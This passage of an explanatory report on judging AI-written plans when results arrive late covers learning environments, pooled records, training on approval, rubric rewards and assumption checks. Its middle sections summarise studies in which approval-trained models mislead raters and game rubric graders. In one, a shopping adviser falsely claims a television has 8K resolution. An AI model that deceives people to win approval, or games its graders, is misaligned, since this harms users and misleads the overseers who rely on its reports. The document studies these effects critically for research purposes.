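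The researchers also inferred blame from what players did, but someone who holds back aircraft after a defeat may just be playing safe. They had asked after every game whether each adviser had given bad advice, but did not analyse the answers. They give no figure for how many defeats players blamed on the wrong decision, and the "right" strategy was the one that had scored best in these games. The experiment also did not vary the delay. All the players could see a running score, and no group received separate feedback on each decision, so the study can't show that late feedback caused the mistakes.

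Even so, the players had advantages that the clinic reviewer lacks. They made all the decisions themselves, knew what they had done, and could try again within minutes.

### When experience can be trusted

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a blog post about education, repeats his example of a meteorologist, who works in a kind environment. She has plenty of current data, knows how weather systems develop, and soon sees whether it rained.

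*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts Hogarth's most memorable example of a wicked environment, an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. Many of those patients did fall ill because he was infecting them, and their illness seemed to confirm his hunches.

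Something milder can happen with plans if the clinic network gives the reviewer's favourite the best manager and a larger budget. That plan will probably do better than the others, and the reviewer will take this as evidence of good judgement, so the experience strengthens a mistaken belief.

Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied experts who decide well under pressure, such as fire commanders, expected to disagree about when to trust professional intuition. They largely agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain cues with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback.

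Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, because early signs exist and the nurses soon find out which babies were ill. Someone who predicts the price of a single share fails the first condition, because the price should already reflect any useful public information. The first condition doesn't require certainty, since poker players can become skilled even though the best bet often loses.

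There may well be regular signs of whether a plan will succeed that reviewers have little chance to learn. For example, out-of-date phone numbers are a fairly regular sign that text reminders will disappoint. But a reviewer who gets one unclear result a year may never discover this from experience, even if it would be obvious in a large and clean set of records. Poor performance by experienced reviewers is therefore weak evidence that the success of plans is unpredictable.

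Kahneman and Klein also point out that one person can be expert in some parts of a job and not in others. Their examples are finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get ample feedback on short-term tasks but "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on long-term judgements. Reviewers of plans are in a similar position. They will hear within days if the booking software can't send texts, so they can become good at spotting unworkable steps. They may feel equally sure when they predict how patients will respond, though they have had little chance to learn this. Their confidence is no guide to their accuracy, because people can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one.

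### Can organisations learn from pooled records?

Organisations can pool results instead of relying on one reviewer's memory, which solves the problem of small samples but doesn't shorten the delay. If 50 clinic networks each carried out one plan a week from each of the two planning agents above, they would reach 385 plans per agent in eight weeks, but they would have to wait another year for all the results.

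There is good evidence that statistical rules can use such records better than people use their own experience. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction. Mechanical prediction was more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Statistical rules can find weak cues in a large record and apply them consistently. Lenders now largely rely on such rules to decide on personal loans.

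Loans, however, are especially well suited to a rule. Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for using one: confidence that it uses the right variables, a result that can be measured reliably, many similar cases, a benefit that justifies the cost, and circumstances that are unlikely to change. Plans to reduce missed appointments might meet these conditions, because many clinics have the same problem and count it in the same way, but a plan to open a new kind of clinic would not.

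The pooled results also need to be reasonably independent. If one strike affects 20 clinics, their results aren't 20 separate tests. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of results in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the required sample from 385 results to 751. Differences between clinics can also mislead, as they probably did in the raw figures from the second Penda trial.

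Pooling only partly solves the problem of rejected plans. If every network rejects the same kind of plan, even a million records will contain no results for it. If networks have different standards, some will have carried out plans that others would have rejected, and those results are useful to everyone. This advantage shrinks if all the networks adopt the same AI reviewer. A more dependable remedy is to carry out a small random sample of rejected plans, provided that the plans are cheap and their failure would harm nobody.

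People may also ignore the record. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. The training school sent back statistics showing that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate. A pooled record won't help much if each reviewer feels that the plan in front of them is an exception.

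AI planners add a further difficulty because the developer can replace the model at any time. Suppose this happens every six months. At one plan a week, the organisation gets 26 plans from each version and stops using that version before the first one-year result arrives. Collecting 385 plans in six months would take about 15 a week, and the results would still be about a model no longer in use. They would help reviewers judge its successor if the two made similar mistakes, but the organisation would have to assume that they did. An update could remove an old weakness or introduce a new one that reviewers would have no reason to look for based on the earlier records.

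Records about actions stay useful longer than records about the agent that proposed them. For example, whether text reminders reduce missed appointments doesn't depend on which model suggested them. An organisation that files its results only by agent and version will lose most of this information at every update. It can keep using the information if it also records what each plan did and in what circumstances.

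## What happens when models are trained on approval of their plans

If a plan's results take a year to arrive, a developer who wants a better planning agent sooner has to train it on something else. The obvious substitute is approval, which a reviewer can give within minutes. Developers already train models on approval for shorter tasks, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the first model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

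With plans, this could produce an agent that is better at getting approval but no better at planning. The argument has three premises:

- Training rewards ratings, so the model produces more of whatever raters like.
- Raters judge a plan before they can see its outcome, so they have to predict it.
- The model's own text influences their prediction.

If all three are true, training can raise the raters' prediction without improving the result.

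Training on approval rewards a model for plans that raters score highly. When a plan takes longer to work than to read, raters have to predict whether it will succeed. The puzzle experiments in the previous section provide some evidence that the text can influence their judgment. Students in those experiments were more than twice as likely to accept a wrong answer after a conversation with the adviser as after seeing only its answer.

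The conclusion is only that training *can* have this effect. A model can also earn higher ratings by writing better plans. Which happens probably depends on whether raters can tell a better plan from one that only sounds better.

### A shopping adviser trained on customer satisfaction

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied when raters gave their ratings, to test whether the harm comes from asking them to predict the consequences of advice. Foresight feedback is given before those consequences are visible, and hindsight feedback is given after real or simulated consequences.

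The difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop have which features, and let *z* be the customer's state of mind after talking to an adviser. EU(*s*, *z*) is the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state *s* and they act on *z*. In simplified form, the two values are

foresight value = Σₛ *b*(*s* | *z*) × EU(*s*, *z*)

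hindsight value = Σₛ *P*(*s*) × EU(*s*, *z*)

where *b* is the probability the customer gives to each state after the conversation, and *P* is the probability given by a world model, a program that predicts consequences without having seen the conversation. The adviser's words can change *b* but not *P*. They still affect the hindsight value through what the customer decides to buy, which is what advice is for.

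Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the adviser has made them 95% sure that the cheapest one has it. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, so the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the chance is 20% under the world model, the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. A more emphatic answer that makes the customer 99% sure raises the foresight value to 0.98 but doesn't change the hindsight value.

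Liang and colleagues built a shop of this kind. The adviser saw a table of the prices and eight features of three products, but the customer could not see the features. Each customer had one requirement, and scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed to meet it. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so a customer who spent $1,860 when $1,438 would have been enough scored 0.77.

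The advisers were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, rated the service and simulated the consequences. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared two conversations and chose the better one straight away. With "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the adviser said a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, though the table did not specify its resolution. Training with partial hindsight instead led to lower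 satisfaction (0.41) but higher utility (+0.18). Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

They then tested two versions of the Llama-3-8B adviser on 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios. Participants rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

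| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the reveal | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who had only those would have had no reason to prefer the better adviser.

The raters during training were simulated, though, and the evidence that they resembled real customers is weak. In a separate check, the simulated rater's choice matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of about 75%. The models are also far weaker than current ones, and a stronger model might be more accurate and more persuasive. Still, training on immediate ratings led the adviser to give false answers even though it had the correct information.

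### Can a model simulate the consequences of its own plans?

Nobody has a reliable simulator for a clinic or a new business. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation helps even if the model simulates the outcomes itself and does so inaccurately. The simulation's errors don't depend on what the model tells the customer, so the model gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. In their test, Llama-2-7B simulated the consequences of its own advice, and utility was +0.12, nearly as high as the +0.18 with the much larger simulator.

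This is good evidence for shopping, but even a weak simulator had little to forecast there, because the product table lists whether a television has 8K resolution. The consequences of a plan are much harder to simulate, and a planner and a simulator that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the clinic network's agent assumes that patients miss appointments because they forget. The same model then simulates the following year, in which the reminders go out, patients remember, and the rate of missed appointments falls to 12%. A reviewer who sees this simulation approves the plan. In reality, many of the phone numbers are out of date, which the model overlooked both when planning and when simulating. Hindsight feedback has rewarded a poor plan even though the agent did not try to mislead anyone.

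Training could even make such errors more common. In the formula above, the adviser's words can't change *P*, but the choice of plan determines which errors in *P* matter. If the simulator overrates reminders and underrates evening appointments, training will favour plans with reminders. This is another case of the optimiser's curse. Using a different model as the simulator would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

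Keeping persuasive text out of the simulator's input is also harder for plans. In the shop, the simulator needed only the customer's choice of product. To simulate a plan, it has to read the plan, and a confident forecast there may sway it as it would a reviewer. A developer could first reduce the plan to a bare list of steps, but Liang and colleagues did not test anything like this.

Partial hindsight can be accurate but covers only the option a customer chose, much as an organisation sees results only from the plans it accepts. One adviser trained with partial hindsight told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although the table listed a $770 one that also had them. The customer bought the more expensive machine, learned that it met the requirement, and had no reason to complain.

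The simulation must also run long enough for a latent failure to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that, when hindsight covers *N* steps, the estimated difference in utility between two ways of advising lies within

γᴺ⁺¹ × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference. Here γ is the discount factor, which says how much a benefit loses in value with each step of delay, and *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. The bound shrinks exponentially as *N* grows, but slowly when γ is close to 1. If benefits lose 1% of their value a month, a simulated year still allows an error of up to 88% of the largest possible difference. That is a worst case, and most plans would show much of their effect sooner. But the proof gives little assurance about a plan whose main flaw appears in its third year.

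Training on real outcomes avoids the problem of shared errors. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model forecasts past events using only information from before each event, and its reward depends on what then happened. A model that acts as judge usually re-examines the information the forecaster had, whereas the outcome adds new evidence. Developers don't have to wait for the outcomes, because the events are already over. The method works for questions whose answers are on record, such as whether a rate fell by a certain date, but a plan that nobody carried out has no recorded outcome.

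### Training that misled real evaluators

Simulated customers are a poor substitute for people when testing whether training makes text more misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the answers of small models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Another wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

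Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose, and evaluators accepted many more wrong answers:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
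| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming result has a fairly clear explanation. Training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, and evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own. After training, wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had more trouble finding their errors.

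Later work has cast serious doubt on the question-answering results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, which left the trained model little chance of being right. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could not have identified a right answer anyway.

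Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and their other, smaller changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. So most of the gain came from the full passages.

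Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Their version of the model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which may have distorted the results there too. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the original study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

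Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that many developers have to cut long texts. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with little time can't check a long document either. This is an unconvincing description of ordinary RLHF, since a developer would normally try to supply the missing text. It describes plan review better, because no developer can supply next year's attendance figures, and a reviewer may not have the patient records either.

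The effect of training on approval may depend on whether the rater has the facts needed to check the answer. In the repeated experiment, training improved accuracy when both the model and the reward model had the passage. In the shopping study, the adviser had the facts but the rater giving immediate feedback did not, and training produced false claims. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, training on approval should improve the parts of a plan that a reviewer can check, such as whether the booking software can send texts, and should mainly make the forecast more persuasive.

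Training on approval can increase deception only slightly, or in some models and not others. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to those of its untrained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so training on simulated approval can raise the approval of real people. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures match results from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, so false claims can explain little of the improvement in sales. On social media, disinformation nearly tripled in one model's posts and fell by up to 29% in the other's. El and Zou did not measure whether buyers were happy with their purchases.

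### Rubrics instead of overall approval

A developer can also change what training rewards by replacing the overall rating with a rubric, which lists specific requirements. A plan that makes a good impression but lacks substance should then be less likely to score well. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) applied this method to research plans, which are slow and expensive to test by experiment.

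The rubrics came from published papers. One language model read each paper and picked out up to three new insights. For each insight, it wrote the research goal the scientists had faced, 15 requirements for a good plan, and a reference solution. A second model cut the requirements to 10 and kept the best example from each paper. This gave 6,872 training goals in machine learning, with further sets from medicine and preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

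The model in training, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model, which did not change during training, graded the plan using the rubric and the reference solution. The grader first listed weaknesses and then went through the ten requirements. A requirement counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, for instance that a plan should be specific and not waste effort. The reward was

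(requirements satisfied / requirements in the rubric) − penalty

with a penalty of 1 for a plan longer than 750 words or in the wrong format. Grading is easier than planning here because the grader knows what the paper's own solution involved.

Goel and colleagues report that training raised rubric scores by 12–22% relative to the original model, although their detailed results show gains of 10–15% within a single field. Three stronger models did the scoring. If a model satisfied 50% of the requirements before training, a 12% relative gain would bring it to 56%.

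Machine learning experts also compared the two models' plans for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original model's. They expected the trained model's plan to lead to better research outcomes in 73.4% of comparisons, but judged it more feasible in only 36.4% and clearer to execute in 43.7%.

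Nobody carried out these plans, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, so the experts' predictions of the outcomes are also foresight feedback. When Si and colleagues tested AI-written ideas, such predictions proved too optimistic. The lower feasibility scores are another reason for caution, because participants in the Si study left out expensive parts of some AI ideas.

The rubrics reflect some real experience, since they come from finished research. But they come from papers that scientists chose to publish, and some requirements describe one paper's method rather than what any good plan would need. For example, one rubric on improving the instructions for software tools requires the system to decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions. A plan with an equally good way of deciding when to stop could lose credit.

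A rubric score can also hide a fatal flaw. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that the usual score is a weighted average, so meeting easy requirements can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a rubric for the clinic plan has ten equally weighted requirements, one of which is to check the phone numbers. A plan that meets the other nine scores 0.9. A plan that includes the check but lacks a timetable and a summary for managers scores 0.8, although it is far more likely to work. The developer could give the check more weight, but would have to know beforehand how much it mattered.

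During Goel and colleagues' training, the frozen grader's scores kept rising, but after about step 120, a stronger model's scores for the same plans no longer rose as fast. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The researchers used the version from step 100 for their main results, so a stronger grader can at least help a developer decide when to stop training.

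A stronger grader during training helps more, but it can't fix an incomplete rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions and had three leading models check the grading. They measured the share of credits gained since the previous check that all three models rejected. With a weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

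Even after training with the strong grader, model judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues studied answers to questions, but a rubric for plans could easily have the same weakness, because checking that a plan contains a risk section is easier than checking that it names the right risks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some requirements during training so that the model can't rely on any one of them. This may reduce overfitting to the rubric, but it can't make up for requirements missing from the rubric.

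### What a more persuasive planner does to a review

In the earlier arithmetic, a review brought the share of poor plans down from 40% to 31%. Suppose that training on approval makes poor plans more convincing without making any plan better, so that the reviewer passes 85% of the poor ones instead of 60%, and still 90% of the good ones. For every hundred plans:

| | Good plans | Poor plans | All plans |
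|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Accepted | 54 | 34 | 88 |
| Rejected | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Of the 88 accepted plans, 34 (39%) are poor, compared with 40% without any review. Half of the rejected plans are good, so a rejected plan is now as likely to be good as poor.

The 85% is an assumption. It represents a rise of 25 percentage points, about as large as Wen and colleagues reported for their question-answering tasks, where the effect is now in doubt. The calculation also assumes that training improves no plans, but Goel and colleagues' experts thought it had improved many. If training also reduced the share of poor plans among those received from 40% to 30%, 29% of the accepted plans would be poor, slightly fewer than before training. If it reduced that share only to 32%, the proportion of accepted plans that are poor would stay the same.

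The organisation would have trouble telling from its acceptance rate whether the plans had improved or only become more convincing. The rate rises from 78% to 88% if the plans are only more convincing, and to about 89% if they are more convincing and fewer of them are poor.

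## Finding and testing the assumptions a plan depends on

A plan earns credit under a rubric for checking the phone numbers only if the person who wrote the rubric thought of them. A human reviewer has the same difficulty, because the clinic plan describes what staff will do and the reviewer has to work out what must be true for it to succeed.

### True assumptions and missing ones

Suppose the agent lists three assumptions at the end of its plan: the booking software can send texts, most patients own a mobile phone, and the clinics will keep their present opening hours. The reviewer checks all three and finds them true. The plan can still fail, because the list leaves out the assumption that the phone numbers on file are current.

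An assumption is load-bearing if finding it false would change whether the reviewer should accept the plan. Many load-bearing assumptions never appear in the plan's own list, and some that do appear are harmless:

| Assumption | In the plan's list? | What the reviewer should do if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The booking software can send texts | Yes | Reject the plan, or ask for another kind of reminder |
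| The clinics will keep their opening hours | Yes | Accept it with a new timetable |
| The phone numbers on file are current | No | Hold it back until staff have corrected the records |
| Patients miss appointments because they forget | No | Reject it, since reminders will do little |
| The network will keep its name | No | Accept it and reword the texts |

Any plan depends on many assumptions, most of which are harmless, like the one about the network's name. Listing more of them can therefore make a plan look more careful without making it safer.

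The plan's success depends on how many patients' phone numbers are current. To bring missed appointments down from 20% to 12%, the reminders must prevent 40% of them. If the agent expects reminders to halve missed appointments among patients who receive them, its plan requires at least 80% of patients to receive one. If only 70% do, the rate falls to 13%. If fewer than 40% do, the plan would miss its target even if every reminded patient turned up. These figures assume that patients with outdated numbers miss appointments as often as everyone else. If they miss more, an even larger share of the numbers must be current.

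A receptionist could test the assumption by calling 100 patients chosen at random. If 65 of the numbers were right, the true share of correct numbers would probably lie between 55% and 74%, and the plan would fall short unless reminders worked better than the agent expected. Once someone thinks of this test, it takes a day or two to run.

### Assumption-Based Planning

Around the end of the Cold War, the American research organisation RAND developed a method for finding such assumptions in the US Army's long-range plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps, which start from a plan that already exists:

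1. Identify the load-bearing assumptions.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, meaning those that a plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Define shaping actions, which usually try to keep an assumption true.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

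Unstated assumptions make the first step difficult. Dewar and colleagues advise looking for choices in the plan and asking what would make them right. An army that decides to stress attack could have stressed defence, so its choice must rest on some belief about the world. A promise to produce excellent soldiers reveals much less, because no army would plan to produce bad ones. In the clinic plan, a promise to put patients first reveals nothing, but the choice of texts over letters fairly quickly raises the question of which phone numbers the clinics hold.

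When RAND's researchers applied the method to a draft of future Army doctrine, they and the draft's writers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight unstated. Dewar and colleagues list some of these and remark that, in retrospect, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective. If they were not, the doctrine would be in serious trouble. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces was not load-bearing, because the Army could operate the same way without them.

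For the second step, the researchers told 16 experts from RAND and the Army to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army's role had become. From these questions, the researchers learned which changes the experts thought plausible, then looked for assumptions that those changes would overturn. The clinic's reviewer could try something similar by asking colleagues to imagine they had been away for a year, and what they would ask before guessing whether missed appointments had fallen.

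This step looks for future changes, which suits an army planning decades ahead, but a reviewer also has to check whether each assumption is true today. The clinic's phone numbers, for example, are already out of date.

The remaining steps deal with assumptions that nobody can settle in advance. In his later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar illustrates shaping and hedging with an unreliable car. Having it repaired before a dinner date is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case it breaks down is hedging. At the clinics, receptionists could confirm each patient's number at every visit (shaping), and the network could prepare reminder letters in case the texts don't get through (hedging).

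A signpost must be hard to misread. The share of texts that bounce is a poor signpost, because a text to a number that now belongs to someone else doesn't bounce. The share of patients who tell the receptionist they got a reminder would be better, if someone keeps tracking it after the plan is approved.

An organisation can't take every possible precaution at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest that a precaution can wait if there will be enough warning to take it before the assumption fails, or if taking it afterwards would still work soon enough. Suppose the clinics need four months to correct their records and would notice the problem two months into the year. The reminders wouldn't work properly until half the year was over, so the network should start correcting the records now.

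Planners find hedging actions by imagining in some detail a world in which the assumption has failed. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the oil company Shell, which was considering a costly platform for extracting gas in the North Atlantic. The project depended on high gas prices, and an informal European limit on Soviet gas helped keep them high. Shell imagined a reforming Soviet Union that would sell its gas cheaply in Europe, and made an extra effort to reduce the platform's cost. It also identified Mikhail Gorbachev as a possible leader of such reforms. The story shows how hedging works, but it is weak evidence of how often hedging helps, because people tend to retell the scenarios that came true.

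### The Key Assumptions Check and the evidence for both methods

Intelligence analysts use a shorter exercise, described in the guide *Key Assumptions Check*. They write down their current conclusion for everyone to see, list all the premises, stated or unstated, that must be true if the conclusion is, and challenge each one. They then keep only the premises the conclusion needs and consider what might make those fail. The guide recommends the exercise above all at the start of a project, but also when a group has worked on an issue for so long that its view may have become fixed.

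There is little evidence that either method improves judgement. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can "prove" a planning method, and that following one plan over time can't prove it either unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They propose judging the method by whether planners find it useful, but this rates its apparent quality and so has the same weakness as a reviewer's approval of a plan.

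In one of the anecdotes in Dewar's book, he and his colleagues pointed out to a manufacturer in late 2000 that its plans seemed to assume continued strong economic growth. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully considered one. According to Dewar, a typical application of the method finds at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. This is encouraging, but the planners might have found some of these assumptions without the method.

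The Key Assumptions Check belongs to a family of structured techniques used in intelligence work, and the evidence on these is similarly thin. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that American agencies did not systematically evaluate them. The few relevant experiments were old and tested other techniques in the family. Structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In two more, developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders reply that analysts use scenarios to prepare for several futures, not to predict which will happen. Scenarios serve the same purpose in Assumption-Based Planning, but a reviewer who has just imagined a vivid failure may still overestimate how likely it is.

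Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of intelligence publications. Those that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes, although, according to RAND's summary of the report, key assumptions were sometimes unclear even in these. The comparison did not cover whether the publications' judgements proved right. Both methods take little enough effort to be worth trying, but the case for them rests mainly on common sense.

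### Deciding which assumption to check first

A reviewer who has found several doubtful assumptions may have time to check only one. Value of information offers a way to choose. One version measures how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce uncertainty, using entropy. If the reviewer gives a plan probability *p* of succeeding, the entropy in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

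It is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the reviewer is certain either way. Let *q* be the probability that the answer to the question is yes, *p*₁ the reviewer's belief after a yes, and *p*₀ their belief after a no. The expected reduction in entropy is

value of information = H(*p*) − [*q*H(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*)H(*p*₀)].

Suppose the reviewer gives the clinic plan a 0.6 chance of reaching its target, and a 0.5 chance that enough of the phone numbers are current. Finding that enough are current would raise the first estimate to 0.9, and finding that too few are would lower it to 0.3. These two estimates average 0.6, as they must if the reviewer's beliefs are consistent. The entropy of the reviewer's belief about reaching the target is 0.971 bits now. After the check it would be either 0.469 or 0.881 bits, for an average of 0.675. The check's expected information gain is therefore about 0.30 bits.

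Bits alone can't tell the reviewer whether to make the check, because the decision also depends on the stakes. Suppose that success would be worth $100,000. The table shows three possible losses from failure, with the same beliefs in each case:

| Loss if the plan fails | Best decision without the check | If the records are good | If the records are bad | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
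| $20,000 | Accept (worth $52,000) | Accept ($88,000) | Accept ($16,000) | $0 |
| $100,000 | Accept (worth $20,000) | Accept ($80,000) | Reject ($0) | $20,000 |
| $300,000 | Reject (worth $0) | Accept ($60,000) | Reject ($0) | $30,000 |

The check yields 0.30 bits every time. In the first case it is worth nothing, because the reviewer would accept the plan whatever the answer. A question that moves belief from 50% to either 55% or 45% yields only about 0.007 bits, but if the plan would gain or lose $10 million, the answer is worth $500,000 to a reviewer who would otherwise be indifferent between accepting and rejecting the plan.

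### Testing whether models ask informative questions

These calculations can start only after someone has come up with a question. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this, using 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events and prices roughly reflect how likely bettors think each event is. For each question, eight models read the same set of up to ten news articles and proposed a crux, an uncertain factual question whose answer could change the conclusion. Events had to settle the crux within a given 30-day period. Another model later searched the news to find when the crux was settled and what the answer was.

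The score depended on how far the market price moved, comparing its average over the 24 hours before the answer with its average over the 24 hours after. Only one answer ever comes true, so nobody can observe both *p*₁ and *p*₀. Dai and colleagues therefore scored each observed move from *p* to *p*′ as

*p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)).

If prices reflect sound beliefs, this averages to the value of information. In the clinic example, it gives 0.33 bits for good records and 0.27 for bad ones, which again average 0.30.

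Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, averaging 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a crux settled at a random time. Only two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.014) and GPT-5.4 (0.013), did significantly better than random timing, and Dai and colleagues did not adjust these tests for the number of models. A move from 50% to about 57% scores 0.016 bits, and a move from 50% to 55% scores 0.007. Picking the best hour for each question in hindsight would have averaged 0.129 bits.

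The best cruxes still improved forecasts somewhat. Dai and colleagues had three other models forecast the same market questions with and without the answer to a crux. Giving them the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes reduced their mean squared error from 0.198 to 0.176.

The score depends heavily on timing. One market question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would both arrest and charge one. The price moved when the police arrested two suspects, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. Yet anyone who had known in advance that the police would arrest and charge a suspect would also have known the answer to Claude's question.

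Unrelated news can also move a price, which makes any single score unreliable. More importantly for plans, the models had to predict what would be in the news within 30 days, while a clinic reviewer can look up the phone numbers today. The low scores therefore don't show that models are bad at suggesting facts to look up. Newer models may also do better.

### Comparing a model's repeated forecasts

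A reviewer could instead run a model several times on the same question and see where the runs disagree. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) compared these disagreements with the cruxes that a model names beforehand. The study used 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as an airline's possible bankruptcy. One small GPT model forecast each game nine times, and another forecast each event about 30 times.

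The researchers then had a model compare the forecasts in pairs and list the factual questions on which they disagreed. Two forecasts can disagree on such questions and still reach the same conclusion. For example, both may predict that a team will win, one because it will have few turnovers (lost possessions) and the other because it will rebound well despite many turnovers.

Finally, a program grouped differently worded versions of the same question. The number of questions grows quickly, because nine forecasts make 36 pairs and 30 make 435. Comparing every question with every other would take about 13,000 judgements per game and a million per event. Reber and colleagues used a reranker, a model that scores how well two texts match, which they estimate needs 86 times less computing than a language model acting as judge. They also limited each list to 25 questions for the main comparison,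 and the matching then took 6.4 hours of processor time. Fewer runs would save money but miss some disagreements. In basketball, five runs produced 61% of the distinct questions that nine did, and the list was still growing at nine.

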